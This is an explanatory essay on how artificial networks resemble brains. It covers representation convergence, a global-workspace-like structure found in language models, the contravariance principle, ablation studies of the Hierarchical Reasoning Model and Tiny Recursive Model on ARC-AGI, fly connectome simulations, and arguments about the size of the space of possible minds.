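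Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because they are larger. They shuffled the items so that they no longer matched, measured how high the scores were by chance, and corrected for this. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the networks were still similar to some extent in which items they placed close together. For example, two networks might both place dogs near wolves but differ in how far they place dogs from bridges.

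Two networks can behave the same and be organised very differently, at least when the task is as narrow as drawing one picture. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that drew practically identical pictures but had learned to do so in different ways. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary process in which people chose pictures they found interesting, and others from ordinary training. In the evolved networks, single units often controlled a meaningful feature, such as how far a mouth was open. In the trained networks, the same information was spread across many units and mixed together.

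### A structure that resembles a global workspace

The studies so far compare patterns of activity, but Gurnee and colleagues looked for a particular form of organisation. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work separately and outside awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of them, and a person can then report it and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the circuits that adjust a reader's posture without the reader's awareness with a plan to go shopping, which the reader can describe and change.

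Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* traces the idea of a workspace to AI designs from the 1950s, including one that Allen Newell compared to mathematicians solving problems together around a blackboard. Bernard Baars turned the idea into a theory of human consciousness in the 1980s. A workspace is thus a general way for many specialized parts to work together, and an engineer might arrive at it without studying a brain.

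Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which change in a layer's activity would most raise the model's chance of producing that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to find the pattern of activity that makes each word available in any context. The J-space is their name for the part of the activity that a small number of these patterns can describe.

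In one experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. The arithmetic didn't appear in its output, but "nine" appeared in the J-space at middle layers and "seven" at later ones. In another, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. It would have answered "Soccer", but when they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

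The researchers next tested whether the J-space mattered more than other activity about the same concept. They split the activity for each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically only 6 to 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part brought the new answer into the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

Routine processing seems to work without the J-space. While the model was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage's language as French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it kept writing in Spanish. When they suppressed the main contents of the J-space, the model remained fluent but struggled with complicated reasoning.

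Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the neural version of the theory, were impressed. Dehaene and colleagues also list important differences:

- The brain sustains its workspace with loops between areas, while a transformer's activity passes through the layers once for each token.
- The theory predicts special workspace neurons with long fibres. The J-space uses the same units as everything else.
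- In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and all at once. The model shows some signs of this, but the evidence is incomplete.
- The J-space can hold about 25 words at a time, though these seem to form only about six distinct ideas. Estimates for human working memory are typically three or four items.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible moral status of AI, are more cautious in the same collection of commentaries. They accept that some of the model's information is specially available for report and reasoning, but they are not yet convinced that this information forms one system, since different items might become available through unrelated mechanisms. They also see a possible bias in the method. It selects patterns for their effect on the output, and such patterns could have wide effects even if they had little else in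 common. The original researchers also have not shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialists, which the theory requires.

Anthropic invited these commentaries, and the main experiments used its own models, so an outside replication matters. Nanda reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but leaves open whether this memory is like a global workspace.

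Nanda also explains why a working memory would develop without anyone planning it. To compute (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass, a model has to represent the number seven somewhere, although seven appears in neither the question nor the answer. If many circuits produce and use that number, it is efficient for them all to represent it the same way. This reasoning applies to any system that solves problems in several steps. The J-space therefore resembles the brain's workspace in function and partly in organisation, but hardly in mechanism.

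### Why harder tasks might leave fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, offer a general reason to expect such resemblances, which they call the contravariance principle. Harder tasks have fewer solutions, so an artificial network and a brain that both succeed at a harder task are more likely to be similar. For example, a huge variety of networks can tell a circle from a square on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories.

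They define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. The harder task therefore cannot have more solutions, but its solutions need not be more alike. For example, the whole numbers whose square is at most 100 run from −10 to 10. If the square has to be exactly 100, only −10 and 10 remain, the two that were furthest apart. Similarly, a hard task could rule out all but a few very different designs.

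Yamins and Nayebi try to fill this gap with mathematics. They consider two networks made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and, in the most common version, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two layers are *weakly* aligned if weighted sums of the activity in one reproduce the activity in the other. They are *strongly* aligned if each unit in one matches a unit in the other, apart from a change of scale.

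Their first theorem shows that weak alignment can force strong alignment. Each unit's response bends sharply where its total input passes zero. If the units of two networks bend in different places and the next layer uses those bends, the next layers will differ in a way that no weighted sum can remove. So if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, and the task requires at least *m* of the *d* units in the earlier layer, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of that layer's units must have partners in the other network. For example, if a task needs 600 of a layer's 768 units, at least 78% of them must have partners.

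By the second theorem, if two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at a late layer, the layers before it must be strongly aligned, except in special cases that a random choice of weights would never produce. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

Much of the argument depends on the solutions being minimal, and nobody has shown that trained networks or brains are minimal in the required sense. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that brains are, because spare neurons waste energy. They suggest estimating how much of a layer a task needs by removing units and measuring the loss in performance. Training also doesn't choose weights at random, so it might favour the special cases. An extension of the theorem to transformers implies that units inside the two parts of each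 layer should match, but the individual numbers in the shared memory need not.

The evidence from artificial networks supports the principle fairly well. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025) on networks with loops. When the task was harder, networks with different random starting weights ended up with more similar activity, even though their weights became more different. The tangled and tidy networks that drew the same picture also fit the principle, because drawing one picture is an easy task with many solutions.

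Harder tasks do not always bring networks closer to the brain. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that as recent image classifiers approached and passed human accuracy on a standard set of photographs, they became worse at predicting recordings of neurons in monkeys.

Cao and Yamins can answer that they expect similar solutions only where the tasks, constraints and resources are similar. A model trained to eliminate its last few errors on a set of photographs may learn tricks that no monkey needs. A language model has to predict legal documents and computer code from across the internet, while a brain has to keep a body alive on about 20 watts. The J-space fits this account well, because both systems need to pass on intermediate results, and only the brain has to do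 it with slow, energy-intensive nerve fibres. However, this answer also makes the principle harder to refute. Any failure to converge could mean that the task was too easy or the wrong one. Until researchers can measure both in advance, the principle will explain resemblances better than it predicts them.

Even if the theorems hold for real networks, they limit what a network learns more than they limit its architecture. They address whether networks built from the same kinds of layer develop the same internal patterns in training, not how many other kinds of machine could do the task. A giant table of answers, or one of Rosenbloom's rule-based programs, has no network units to match. Convolutional networks and transformers handle the layout of a picture quite differently, but both can recognise what is in it.

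## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: a design borrowed from the brain and tested part by part

Transformers became capable without much help from neuroscience, but engineers who want a better design still have to search an enormous space. The human brain is the only design we know produces human-level intelligence, so copying it should shorten the search. MIT School of Science's *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* makes this argument. It compares looking for the right algorithm to searching for a needle in a haystack, and credits a better understanding of vision with the first deep learning algorithms.

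A brain has many features, and nobody knows which of them matter. Its areas form loops and hierarchies, its activity has rhythms, its neurons communicate in pulses, and many chemicals change how the neurons respond. If a designer can copy or leave out each of twenty features, there are 2^20 combinations, or about a million. That is a much smaller space than the original one, but testing each combination means building and training a system, so the designer needs a way to guess which features to copy.

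### Which features are worth copying

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, would copy the brain's algorithms and ignore details such as neurons' pulses. His reason, given in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, is that a mechanism can be hopelessly complicated even when its job is simple. For example, lobsters have a cluster of about thirty neurons that produces a steady rhythm. Biologists have mapped its connections and studied it for decades but still can't fully explain how it works, even though an engineer can produce a rhythm with one line of code.

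Byrnes expects something similar of the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, predicts what will happen and chooses outputs that bring rewards. If a circuit helps with that job, there should be an intelligible reason why, and a programmer who knows the reason can write code with the same effect. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he locates the instincts. Evolution would keep an instinct that helped in 500 situations and did harm in 499, even if no tidy principle explained it. Byrnes calls his optimism about the neocortex "a not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

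Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, doubts that engineers need to understand the brain even this well. He is responding to people who expect advanced AI to take a long time because the brain is so complicated, not to Byrnes. He argues that evolution produces complicated and efficient designs whether or not a simple one would work. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, and an animal with a childhood ten times longer would have more chances to be eaten. Evolution therefore favours instincts and clever specialised parts, while an engineer can often use a bigger network and train it more. If a simple network ten times the size of the brain could match it, our brains would still look exactly as they do now, so their complexity is almost no evidence that such a network would fail.

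Kokotajlo's precedent is flight. In the late 1800s a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, including how buzzards soar without flapping. Aeroplanes arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio, and they had no feathers and did not flap. Better engines increased the share of possible designs that could fly, and Kokotajlo expects larger networks to do the same for AI. He calls flight weak evidence because it is only one case. Fusion power is a less encouraging precedent, since we know from the stars that fusion works but still find it hard to build a fusion power station.

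Neither Byrnes nor Kokotajlo thinks a machine must copy the brain's mechanism. They differ about organisation. Byrnes expects the brain's algorithms to be a good route to general intelligence, while Kokotajlo thinks scale may make them unnecessary. Kokotajlo would consider a missing feature a serious obstacle if someone showed that AI needs it and that engineers will not soon find a way to supply it. Showing that AI needs a feature calls for experiments that change only that feature, and researchers have run several of these on a single brain-inspired network.

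### A slow module and a fast one

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites three findings about the brain in support of the model's design. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas do. The areas also work at different speeds, which show up as slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100). And many connections run from higher areas back to lower ones, which lets the brain refine its first interpretations.

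The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, has a fast module for detailed computation and a slow module for planning. Each module's state is a list of numbers. The fast module updates its state several times, using the puzzle, its own previous state and the slow module's state. The slow module then updates once, using the fast module's latest state, and the cycle starts again. After the last cycle, the model computes its answer from the slow module's state.

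The slow module is there because networks that loop tend to settle quickly into a state that no longer changes, after which more steps achieve nothing. In HRM, each update of the slow module makes the fast module start settling towards a new state, which should keep the computation going for longer.

The resemblance to the brain is loose. Both modules are ordinary four-layer transformers. In the experiments, the fast module updates twice for each update of the slow one, whereas the brain's gamma waves are about 4 to 25 times as fast as its theta waves. Wang and colleagues say that their modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

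They also wanted a learning method that a brain might plausibly use. The standard way to train a looping network is to store every step and then apply backpropagation through all of them, and a brain is unlikely to keep such a record. HRM applies it only to the last update of each module. The justification assumes that the state has settled. In the simplest case the state is one number, *z*, which settles at a value *z*\* that satisfies *z*\* = *f*(*z*\*, *θ*), where *θ* is a weight. The effect of a small change in the weight is then

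d*z*\*/d*θ* = (∂*f*/∂*θ*) × 1/(1 − *J*) = (∂*f*/∂*θ*) × (1 + *J* + *J*² + ...)

Here *J* measures how strongly each state depends on the previous one. HRM keeps only the 1. If *J* is 0.5, this shortcut gives half the true effect, and if *J* is 0.9, it gives a tenth. The direction of the correction is still right when *J* is a single number, but in a real network *J* is a large matrix, and the direction may be wrong as well.

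An outer loop runs the model on a puzzle for up to 16 rounds, each starting from the state in which the last one ended. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the weights. A small additional part learns when to stop. Wang and colleagues offer biological reasons for these features too, comparing the rounds to brain rhythms that control when learning happens, and the stopping rule to people's ability to switch between quick and deliberate thinking.

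### The claimed scores

The most prominent test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported that a network with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, scored 40.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, had scored 34.5%.

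The 1,000 examples are 960 puzzles, each with several pairs of grids. The training program creates up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating or flipping the grids and swapping colours. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count 3,988 original pairs and about 3.6 million training sequences after this step.

The figure of 27 million parameters leaves out a large table of learned numbers. When HRM has to answer, it receives the new grid and a label for the puzzle, but not the puzzle's example pairs. It uses the label to look up numbers in the table that represent the rule to apply. Neri and colleagues found 449 million parameters in this table, so the network has about 6% of the total. The table also means that HRM can't attempt a puzzle unless its example pairs were in the training data. Training on these pairs is legitimate, because the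 data didn't include the answers to the test grids, but a person can solve an unfamiliar puzzle without retraining.

HRM also did well on hard Sudoku puzzles and on finding the shortest path through mazes. Its Sudoku accuracy was nearly perfect after training on 3.8 million puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports an accuracy of 55% after training on 1,000. Ordinary transformers of the same size failed completely when trained on those 1,000 puzzles.

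In the one comparison in the paper that seems to support the design, HRM scored more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-1 as a transformer of the same size. But that transformer lacked both the hierarchy and the outer loop with its stopping rule, so the comparison can't show which of them made the difference.

### ARC Prize takes the model apart

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that are not available online. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives the model's verified score as 32% on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at $1.48 per puzzle including training. The model scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation did not consider meaningful progress. The foundation put the originally claimed ARC-AGI-1 score at 41%. It considered the drop to 32% rather large, but not a sign that the model had merely been tuned to the public puzzles,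 because the score might then have fallen to 10% or less.

Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI company Ndea, then led a series of ablations on the public puzzles.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| One ordinary transformer of about 27 million parameters in place of the two modules | within about 5 points of HRM |
| More or fewer steps for the fast and slow modules | lower score |
| Eight rounds of the outer loop in place of one | score doubles |
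| A fixed 16 rounds in place of the learned stopping rule | slightly lower, by a few points at most |
| Training only on the 400 puzzles used in the test | 31%, down from 41% |
| 300 variants of each puzzle in place of 1,000 | almost no loss |
| 30 variants of each puzzle | within 4% of the best score |

The first row is the direct test of the hierarchy. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives the two scores as 39.0% for HRM and 35.7% for the transformer. Even that small gap may not be due to the hierarchy, because HRM used more computation and nobody had tuned the transformer's training settings. Chance in the choice of puzzles also matters, and it alone gives a score of 39% on 400 puzzles a standard error of about 2.4 points.

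The outer loop made far more difference. Going from one round to two added 13 points. With a single round, HRM and the transformer did equally well. These results explain the doubling in the original paper, where the hierarchical model scored 19% without the outer loop and 39% with it.

Most of the benefit of the loop came during training. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 rounds and tested it with only one. It still scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one round. So the repeated rounds seem to help the network find better weights, and matter less as a way to work longer on a particular puzzle. This does not fit the idea of a slow planning module directing a fast one. The variants of each puzzle also helped more in training than in the test, where the model solves many variants and takes a vote among its answers.

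When the network was trained only on example pairs from the 400 puzzles it would face in the test, without the other 560 puzzles, it lost only ten points, so most of its ability came from those pairs. ARC Prize concludes that training here works as a search for a program for each puzzle, a procedure stored in the weights that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu had used a similar approach without any hierarchy and scored 21%.

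None of this makes the outer loop less brain-like, and Wang and colleagues did cite feedback in the brain. But engineers had already built the Universal Transformer, a transformer with such a loop and a stopping rule. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), which develops another looping network, says the evidence suggests that HRM's gains came largely from recurrence rather than an explicit hierarchy.

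### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, complained that the biological arguments made it hard to tell why HRM had the parts it did. The original paper had no table of ablations to show what each part contributed. In October 2025 she published a simpler version, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), and justified it without referring to the brain.

TRM replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with one two-layer network. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. The network updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the answer and the previous notes, and then uses the notes to update the answer. It does this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. With 7 million parameters in the network and another 449 million in the same kind of lookup table that HRM has, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40% and 5% for HRM.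 *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, records that the TRM paper won the first prize for papers.

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the parts on Sudoku, with 1,000 training puzzles and 423,000 test puzzles.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for the notes and the answer | 82.4% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
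| TRM with two updates of the notes, repeated twice | 73.7% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut for training | 56.5% |

Separate fast and slow networks made the model worse at Sudoku, although they doubled its parameters. This extends ARC Prize's result to a task that needs long chains of steps. ARC puzzles may have been a poor test of the hierarchy, because Wang and colleagues had found that they need few steps and gain little from longer computation. With so few training puzzles, the larger model may have memorised them instead of learning to solve Sudoku.

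The largest loss came from the training shortcut, which Wang and colleagues recommended partly because a brain could plausibly use it. The shortcut assumes that the model's state has settled, but Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM takes only four steps before applying it and that the state has not settled by then. TRM avoids this assumption by applying backpropagation to a complete cycle of updates. Correcting more layers does not always help, though. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) tested a network of 6.8 million parameters that ran through 24 layers of computation on ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. The network scored 51.6% when 6 of those layers received corrections, 56.8% when 18 did, and 52.0% when all 24 did.

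Like HRM, TRM has one state that changes often and another that changes seldom, so its better results can't be explained by saying it has nothing to do with the brain. HRM makes two fast updates for each slow one, and TRM makes six. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the second network and the biological explanation but kept the two timescales, renaming the states "notes" and "answer".

Her account also suggests a plainer reading of the best evidence for HRM's likeness to a brain. Wang and colleagues had measured in how many independent ways each module's activity varies. Their measure, the participation ratio, is

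PR = (Σ *λ*)² / Σ *λ*²

where each *λ* is the amount of variation in one direction. If activity varies equally in ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if it varies in only one, the ratio is 1. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. An untrained copy had about 41 and 42. In mice, too, higher areas of the cortex have higher ratios than lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25 compared with 2.98 in HRM.

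Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. If Jolicoeur-Martineau is right that the slow module simply holds the current answer, its activity has to differ from one Sudoku to the next because the answers differ. A high ratio would then result from where the model keeps its answers, and need not reflect a principle it shares with the mouse cortex.

### Small networks and current scores

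HRM's verified score was already below the record when ARC Prize published it, and the best large language models score far higher than either network. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 a puzzle, a result that the ARC Prize Foundation verified. Such models reason by writing out intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues had called this method "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution", but it was enough for these puzzles.

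The comparison is uneven because Gemini first learned from an enormous amount of other data, while HRM and TRM started with random weights and trained only on puzzles. The looping networks do remarkably well for how little data and how few parameters they use, and ARC Prize's review of the 2025 competition describes networks of this kind as extremely small for their scores. They do not save as much computation as their size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a network that runs the same layers many times has few parameters but still needs computation for every run, and on ARC it repeats those runs for every variant of the puzzle that goes into the vote.

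The Dragon Hatchling, a language model that Adrian Kosowski and colleagues at the company Pathway published in 2025, borrows more from the brain. Its units affect only the units they connect to, and connections between units that are active together grow stronger while the model reads. In the developers' own tests, it performed about as well on language and translation as GPT-2, a transformer design from 2019, with the same training data and the same number of parameters, from 10 million to a billion. This suggests that models of that size can have these features without performing worse, but it gives no reason to think that language models need them.

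### Copying the wiring of a fly

A stricter way to borrow from the brain is to copy an animal's nervous system connection by connection, without deciding in advance which features matter. The fruit fly is the best candidate. In 2024 an international team published the wiring diagram of an adult fly's entire brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections.

A circuit's wiring diagram does not by itself show how the circuit works. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* quotes a history of neuroscience on a dispute of more than half a century between supporters of two theories of how small visual circuits work. In 2017 biologists published the wiring of a circuit that flies use to detect motion, including which connections excite and which inhibit, but even this did not settle which theory was right.

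In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion pathways, which contain 64 types of cell. The wiring diagram gave them the number of connections between cells but not the strength of each connection or how quickly each type of cell responds, so they fitted these values by training the network to detect motion in videos. They used no recordings from flies in the training, yet the network's activity agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies, including which cells respond to movement in a particular direction. Much of the missing information could therefore be inferred from the wiring and the task together.

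Philip Shiu and colleagues fitted much less in their model of most of the fly's brain, also from 2024. They adjusted only one number, the strength per connection. Every neuron in the model adds up incoming pulses and fires when the total passes the same threshold. When the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons in between can trigger feeding, and most of these predictions held in experiments on live flies.

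Here the organisation of a brain, copied onto ordinary chips with crude stand-ins for cells, reproduces some of what the brain does. This is modest evidence against the claim that the mechanism is essential. But the simulated neurons are silent until somebody activates them, and the model has no hormones and does not learn. It can't represent the difference between a hungry fly and a full one, which matters a good deal for feeding.

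Whole-brain emulation, a simulation complete enough to behave as the original would, requires all of that and the wiring too. In 2025 the largest detailed maps of mammalian brain tissue covered about a cubic millimetre, and a mouse's brain is several hundred times larger. Byrnes doubts that even a scan of every neuron and connection in a person's brain would be enough to reproduce that person, because some circuits probably depend on other cells and on signals that the scan would miss. He expects engineers to build human-level AI first. Copying everything avoids having to choose features, but it currently looks slower.

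### What an ablation can establish

An ablation compares a feature with whatever replaces it, under particular conditions. ARC Prize's swap is good evidence that a system doesn't need two modules to score in the high thirties on ARC-AGI-1, because a system without them came close. A low score, such as 10%, would have been harder to interpret, because the hierarchy might have been essential or the transformer might only have needed different training settings.

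An experiment also has to be able to detect a difference if there is one. To test whether more timescales help, Neri and colleagues gave HRM, TRM and a third looping network an extra state that changes at an intermediate speed, without adding parameters. They had only one graphics processor, so they could do little training, and none of the networks solved more than a few puzzles, with or without the extra state. They concluded that the question was still open. In HRM, the change also made the fast module run 24 times per round instead of four, so even a clear improvement could have come from the additional computation.

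Clune's point that a building block may work well only alongside certain others also applies to features borrowed from the brain. Removing the hierarchy from HRM lowers its performance only slightly when the outer loop remains, and the loop may serve some of the same purpose. A brain has no outer loop in which a teacher supplies the correct answer 16 times, so it may need its hierarchy for something that HRM gets in another way. For the same reason, a feature that is useless in a puzzle-solver with 27 million parameters could still be valuable in a robot that must act while it plans.

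An ablation also tests a finished system, whereas the argument for copying the brain is about how to find one. Wang and colleagues started from ideas about the cortex and built a network that did surprisingly well, though mostly for other reasons. Jolicoeur-Martineau then reached a better design by simplifying theirs. Starting from the brain may have shortened the search, even though the analogy was loose and later tests did not support it. Measuring this would require comparing many projects that began with neuroscience to many that did not, including failures that nobody wrote up.

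## Evolution: how large the space is and how little of it was tried

Engineers who copy the brain start from a design that evolution already found. Evolution produced general intelligence without foresight or a design to copy. If the number of possible designs made an unguided search hopeless, evolution should have failed. How encouraging this is for engineers depends on what share of the designs evolution tried and how lucky it was.

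### Counting minds

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so there are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits. In Read the Sequences' *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, applies this to minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. He puts their number at two to the trillionth power, or about 10^(301 billion). He infers that any claim about *all* minds has that many chances to be false, while a claim that *some* mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same argument from a billion yes-or-no design choices, which give about 10^(301 million) minds. Both numbers are illustrations, since nobody has counted the choices.

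Yudkowsky's argument is a good warning against assuming that every AI will resemble a person. But the chances for a general claim to be false are not independent, so a large number of them does not make the claim false. Legg proved that every computable predictor fails on some sequence about as simple as itself, and this holds however many predictors Yudkowsky's space contains.

Yampolskiy's proof that the number of minds is infinite shows that such counts can include minds that barely differ. He treats a mind as a program, so each mind corresponds to a string of bits and therefore to a whole number. If we copy a mind that has a favourite number and add one to that number, he counts the copy as a new mind, and we can repeat this forever. He also offers a proof that changes the design, in which one mind pauses for a nanosecond after every step of its computation, another for two nanoseconds,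 and so on.

Neither series contains anything a designer would want to search for. A favourite number is learned content, so all the minds in the first series share one architecture. The minds in the second series all do the same calculations, and most of them are too slow for any fixed time limit.

Most strings do not encode minds. Yampolskiy notes that a simple procedure would eventually find every mind: go through the whole numbers in order and keep each one that encodes a mind. Checking them is difficult because, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Yampolskiy suggests a time limit on each check. Any practical search does something similar by running a design for a while to see how well it performs, so the time each test takes matters as well as the number of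 designs.

The count also depends on the language used to describe the designs. If every description gets ten extra bits that have no effect, the space becomes 1,024 times larger, but the fraction of descriptions that work stays the same, so a random search is no harder.

A different language can also change the density of working designs. If every string starting with 1 stands for the same working design, and a 0 introduces a description in the old language, more than half of all strings work. But nobody could write this language without already knowing a working design. A search can be easy because a person or an earlier process has put knowledge into the language it uses.

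### Maps of features

An alternative to counting descriptions is to sort minds by their features, as Sloman proposed in a 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. Ball (2022) describes the paper as a call for more systematic thinking about minds, using what researchers had learned from both animals and computers. Sloman wanted one survey of what different minds can do and another of how their internal workings explain those abilities. He thought the space had many discontinuities, rather than being a smooth continuum or a simple division between things with minds and things without.

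Yampolskiy lists 15 properties from Sloman's paper, including whether a system works serially or in parallel, whether it can model other minds, and whether it can postpone a goal. Fourteen are contrasts between two options. If every combination were possible, they would give 2^14, or 16,384, kinds of mind, compared with Yudkowsky's 10^(301 billion) individual minds. The smaller number is no more correct, but it is based on differences that matter when comparing designs.

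In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) draw three such maps, each with three axes, and place actual systems on them to see which regions are empty.

The first map covers living systems without brains, such as bacteria, slime moulds and small "xenobots" that researchers build from frog cells. Its axes are the complexity of a system's spatial layout, computation and development. The second covers animals with nervous systems, along with robots and AI programs. Its axes are computational complexity, interaction between individuals, and agency, which roughly means how far a system's survival depends on what it does. The third map covers pairs of people and AI systems. In the text, its axes are the complexity of the AI, the person's control over the interaction, and the depth of the exchange. The diagram's caption lists the complexity of the person's thinking instead of the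 person's control.

All three maps have large empty regions. On the second, AI systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low. Solé and colleagues attribute this to engineers being able to copy, pause or restart a program, so it does not have to maintain itself as an animal does. They attribute the empty regions of the first map to the limits of evolution and laboratories rather than to impossibility. Evolution uses a narrow range of designs that depends on its history, energy and ways of life, and laboratories can build only what their methods allow. The third map supports this view, because a region of complex AI and rich conversation was mostly empty until large language models filled it.

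But the paper also attributes gaps to "deep constraints and trade-offs", and the maps cannot show which explanation is right for a particular gap or what fraction of possible minds exists. Solé and colleagues say their space "is not metric", meaning they place systems only relative to one another. Stretching an axis would make an empty region look larger without changing any fact about minds. To compare what evolution tried with what was possible, we need something we can count, such as genomes.

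### The genome as a description

A human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. There are 2^(6.2 billion), or about 10^(1.9 billion), possible strings of that length.

Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 10^39 and 10^40 cells have ever lived on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite Eric Baum's rougher estimate of 10^30 to 10^40 creatures. Even if all 10^40 cells had carried different genomes, that would be just enough to cover every possible DNA string of about 66 letters, and a typical gene has more than a thousand. Most cells were near-copies of other cells, and most had genomes far shorter than ours, so the share of human-length strings that evolution tried is practically zero.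 Baum concluded that evolution could not have relied on brute force.

The figure of 10^(1.9 billion) overstates the variety of designs. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves only about a tenth of the human genome, and changes elsewhere mostly make little difference. A tenth of the genome is 620 million bits, which still allows about 10^(187 million) strings.

A genome is also useless without a cell to read it. An egg cell already contains the machinery for copying DNA and making proteins, and a growing embryo needs a suitable environment. The cell is like the programming language, and cells had been evolving for billions of years before there were brains. So 775 megabytes is a limit on what the DNA adds to the cell and its environment, rather than on everything needed to make a person.

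The genome's size certainly does not limit the adult brain, because chance and experience supply the details that the genome leaves out. Cannell argued that the genome is too short to list the brain's connections. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of the destinations of 100 trillion connections would need about 3.6 × 10^15 bits, nearly 600,000 times as many as the genome has. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this shortfall the genomic bottleneck.

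In 2024, Zador and colleagues tested how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. They gave each unit in an artificial neural network a short label, somewhat like the chemical markers that help neurons find their partners. A second, much smaller network, standing in for the genome, used the labels of any two units to compute the strength of the connection between them. The small network could be hundreds of times smaller than the list of weights it replaced, yet before any training of its own, the large network could perform almost as well as a fully trained one. Networks built this way for harder tasks also learned related tasks better.

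This shows that a short description can encode a lot of inborn skill, at least for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. But the researchers trained the small network with backpropagation, so the result doesn't show that mutation and selection would find the description.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it might take to train an AI that transforms the economy. One hypothesis it considers is that such an AI needs about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, or 775 million. Cotra expects the AI to perform about 10^16 floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, for each second of its experience. That is about 13 million FLOP per parameter per second, compared with her estimate of 0.1 to 1,000 for ordinary neural networks. An AI of this kind would therefore have to reuse each parameter far more than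 today's networks do, as an embryo reuses the genome's rules for building cortex.

### How so small a search could succeed

Evolution tried slight variations on designs that already worked, rather than strings drawn at random. A human baby has about 70 new mutations, so nearly all of its genome comes unchanged from two parents who lived long enough to have children. Evolution's success therefore depended on how common better designs are near working ones. Good designs may be far rarer across the whole space.

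Old parts that work can also stay in place while others change. ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that supplies cells with energy, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Yudkowsky explains that once many genes depend on another gene, a mutation in that gene tends to break them all, so selection preserves it. Such a part resembles the stable units in Simon's story of the watchmakers. But evolution can no longer easily replace it, even if a better one exists.

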